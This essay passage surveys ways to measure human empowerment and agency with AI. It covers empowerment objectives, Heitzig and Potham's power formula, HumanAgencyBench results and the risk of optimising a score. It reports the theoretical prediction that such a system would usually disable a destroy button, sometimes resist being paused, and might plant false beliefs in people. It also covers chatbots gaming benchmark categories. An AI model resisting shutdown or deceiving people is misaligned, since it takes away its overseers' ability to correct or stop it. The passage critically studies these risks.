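One remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer targets. Somebody therefore has to decide how much of the user's success to give up for the bystander, and weighting the two people equally is only one option.

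Their version of the measure is also unusual because it uses the mutual information for how people actually behave, instead of the maximum over all the ways they could behave. A woman who always goes to the kitchen scores 0 bits even with all four doors open, because her actions never vary. The measure would record a loss whether someone had manipulated her into going there or she simply liked cooking.

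### The power to attain many goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace channel capacity with a measure inspired by Sen's real freedoms. Let *C* be the chance that a person would attain a certain goal if she pursued it, reduced a little for each step of delay. Her power depends on her chances for all the goals she might conceivably have:

*I* = log₂ (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*ₖ²)

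Squaring the probabilities gives reliable options more weight than doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of the formula from conditions such as this preference for reliability. The exponent only has to be greater than 1, but they think 2 is the natural choice.

If the four rooms are the only possible goals, there is no delay, and the woman knows where each door leads, then every *C* is 1 and she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as before. If the doors have no labels, she can only guess, so each *C* falls to ¼, the squares add up to ¼, and her power is log₂ ¼ = −2 bits. On this scale, 0 means that one result is certain whatever she does. The new measure therefore accounts for a person's limited knowledge, which channel capacity leaves out.

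To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂ (2^(−*ξI*₁) + 2^(−*ξI*₂) + …)

where *ξ* sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. With *ξ* = 1, three ways of dividing 4 bits between two people score as follows:

| First person | Second person | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | −0.09 |

An AI system with this objective would have more reason to free the bystander in the corner than one maximising a plain sum. But its behaviour would depend heavily on *ξ*. Suppose everyone has 1 bit, a choice between two results, and one person loses hers. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain, however large, can make up for her loss if it goes to 2^*ξ* − 1 or fewer other people. That limit is 7 people when *ξ* = 3. When *ξ* = 33, it is more than 8 billion, so one person's loss of her last choice could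 outweigh any gain to the rest of humanity.

The formula also goes wrong if the number of people can change. Every additional person adds a positive term inside the brackets, which lowers *P*. Two people with 2 bits each score 1, but three people with 2 bits each score only 0.42, even though nobody has lost anything. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem by assuming a fixed group of people, and acknowledge that applying the approach at a very large scale would raise questions of population ethics.

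The AI system then adds up *P* over the future, giving less weight to later periods and preferring steady, certain power over power that comes in bursts or depends on luck. It is more likely to choose actions with higher scores, but it does not always choose the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because their measure almost certainly omits some important aspect of power, and a system that pushed the score as high as possible could damage that aspect.

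### Predicted behaviour

For small invented cases, Heitzig and Potham prove that their system would not overwhelm people with options, because someone faced with a huge menu often picks the wrong item. The best number of options is about *e*^*β* − 1, where *β* measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. That is about six options if *β* is 2 and about nineteen if *β* is 3.

It would also check instructions before acting on them. If a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1 per cent, acting immediately gives her a score of 0.89 for the result she wants. Asking her to confirm once raises the score to 0.96, and asking twice does not raise it further. The system would also make binding promises about its conduct, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham also expect, from informal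 reasoning, that it would follow social norms and, in most cases, divide resources equally.

Other predictions are less welcome. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs led them to cooperate. It would usually let a person pause it, unless she relied on it heavily or was likely to pause it often. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing that button would end its help for good. In one numerical example, where its help raises her power from 90 to 100 bits, it leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at any step is below about 1 in 11. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such refusals are undesirable, since the system refuses only when this increases human power as the formula measures it. All of this is theory, and they call for independent researchers to look for ways it could fail.

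Their measure handles one of Mitelut and colleagues' worries well. An AI system can't raise its score by making people want easier things, because the score covers every goal they might have rather than the goals they actually have. But doing so wouldn't lower the score either, so the objective does not protect authenticity. The measure also counts all possible goals equally. If the goals included eight shades of bedroom paint and eight careers, the shades would count as much as the careers.

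An objective that leaves out people's actual aims cannot distinguish a valuable option from a trivial one. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could give more weight to the goals a person probably has. The score would then better reflect the worth of her options, but this could also bring back the incentive to change what she wants, since a person with modest goals would be easier to empower.

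### Scoring chatbots

Researchers can also test how existing systems treat agency, rather than making it an objective. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six kinds of behaviour that they think support agency and tested 25 language models on them. Each kind has 500 requests, which GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies, starting from 10 points and deducting some for each fault.

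In one request, a statistics student asks for help understanding a puzzling result without being told the explanation directly. A reply loses 7 points for giving the answer, 5 for offering a method that requires no thought, 4 for asking no guiding questions, and fewer for other faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment the student could run and scored 10. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained everything, had 18 points deducted and received the minimum score of 0.

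| Behaviour | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% | Four of the newest models tested, 62–81%; twelve older ones, under 10% |
| Avoids manipulating values | 42.1% | Meta 56%, xAI 52%, Anthropic 25% |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% | xAI highest at 51% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Anthropic 60%, Google 43%, Meta 30%, OpenAI 26%, xAI 18% |
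| Encourages learning | 33.5% | Claude 4.1 Opus 62%, GPT-5 43% |
| Maintains social boundaries | 33.0% | Claude 3.5 models 89–94%, Claude 4 models 12–24% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking of companies may have changed. The pattern across model generations is less likely to become outdated. Newer models asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's newer models were much more willing to act as a user's partner or adviser. This supports premise 3, because models became more capable without consistently improving on these behaviours.

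The behaviours can also conflict. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. The test for this uses requests from users with odd priorities, such as someone who cares more about palindromes than money, and a model loses points for steering them back towards money. xAI's models did well on that test but worst at leaving important decisions to the user and at maintaining social boundaries, the two behaviours that most require resisting a request. Sturgeon and colleagues link this pattern to how closely a model follows instructions. Training a model to comply more readily might therefore raise some scores and lower others.

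Some of the grading is open to dispute. Every request about an important decision comes from a user who wants the model to decide and will act on its answer. On the earlier account of delegation, a person can sometimes hand over such a decision without losing her agency. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that she should not do this with a chatbot after a single message. Their caution is sensible because the chatbot knows almost nothing about her, but it reflects a judgement about current chatbots rather than the meaning of agency.

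People also disagree about what counts as support. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the replies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Individual graders agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32), while o3 agreed with the average moderately well (0.58). Four language models agreed with one another more closely, at about 0.72 to 0.80 for the pairs reported. Their scores are therefore consistent, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

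The requests are all in English, and a language model wrote nearly all of them. Each conversation lasts one turn, but dependence on an adviser usually takes longer to develop. No one measured whether users of the high-scoring models had more control over their lives. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials to find out, and say that companies should not use the scores as targets.

### Testing people and AI together

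In 2025, Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson proposed testing people and AI systems together more often, in what they call *centaur evaluations*. In chess, a centaur is a team that pairs a person with a computer. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that testing AI systems alone encourages companies to replace people, and that joint tests would reward systems that make people more effective.

The experiments with medical chatbots show why it matters to test people and models together, since tests of the models alone did not predict how little they would help the people using them. But joint tests take longer and cost more, and their results depend on who takes part, so a system that helps medical students may not help their patients at all.

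A joint score still measures performance. The call-centre tool could do very well in a centaur evaluation if its sentences calmed angry customers, even though the worker only read them aloud. To test her agency, researchers would have to check whether the result changed when her aim did. They could give four workers different aims, such as keeping the customer, ending the call quickly, finding the cause of the complaint or getting the customer a refund, and ask an observer to identify each worker's aim from a recording. If the observer always could, the workers' aims would be making as much difference as the woman's choice among four rooms. If all the calls sounded alike, the tool would be determining what the workers did, even if the calls went well.

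A second check is to test people after taking the tool away, as Bastani and colleagues did with the Turkish students. They would have reached the wrong conclusion if they had measured only how well students solved problems with the chatbot's help.

### Optimising a score

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. Some of this breakdown is due to chance. Suppose a company builds many versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest agency score. If real quality and measurement error contribute equally to the variation in scores, and both follow a bell curve, a version that scores 10 points above average will on average be only 5 points better in real quality. The company overestimates the improvement, but its users still benefit.

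The loss is more serious when a system can raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. An assistant that maximised channel capacity could build 1,020 identical cupboards next to the woman's four rooms and raise her empowerment from 2 bits to 10. HumanAgencyBench has a similar weakness. Every request in its category on clarifying questions leaves out something important, so the category does not test whether a chatbot also asks questions when it already has everything it needs. A company that trained hard for a high score could therefore produce a chatbot that answers "What is the capital of France?" with a question.

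Researchers can make this harder by keeping some tests secret, writing new ones and checking the results against trials with real users. They can also use a measure as a minimum instead of a target. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that human power never fall below its starting level while the system pursues some other aim. A system has less reason to build cupboards if it gains nothing by exceeding the minimum, although it might still build them to make up for locking a door. A strict minimum could also leave it with no permitted action.

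People may want the power to reject a measure of their agency, even a very accurate one. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a working destroy button adds 1 bit to a person's power. The system usually disables the button anyway, because she would lose more power than that over time if she pressed it. This calculation may be correct, but she might want to destroy the system because she disagrees with the definition of power it uses, and she could no longer do so.
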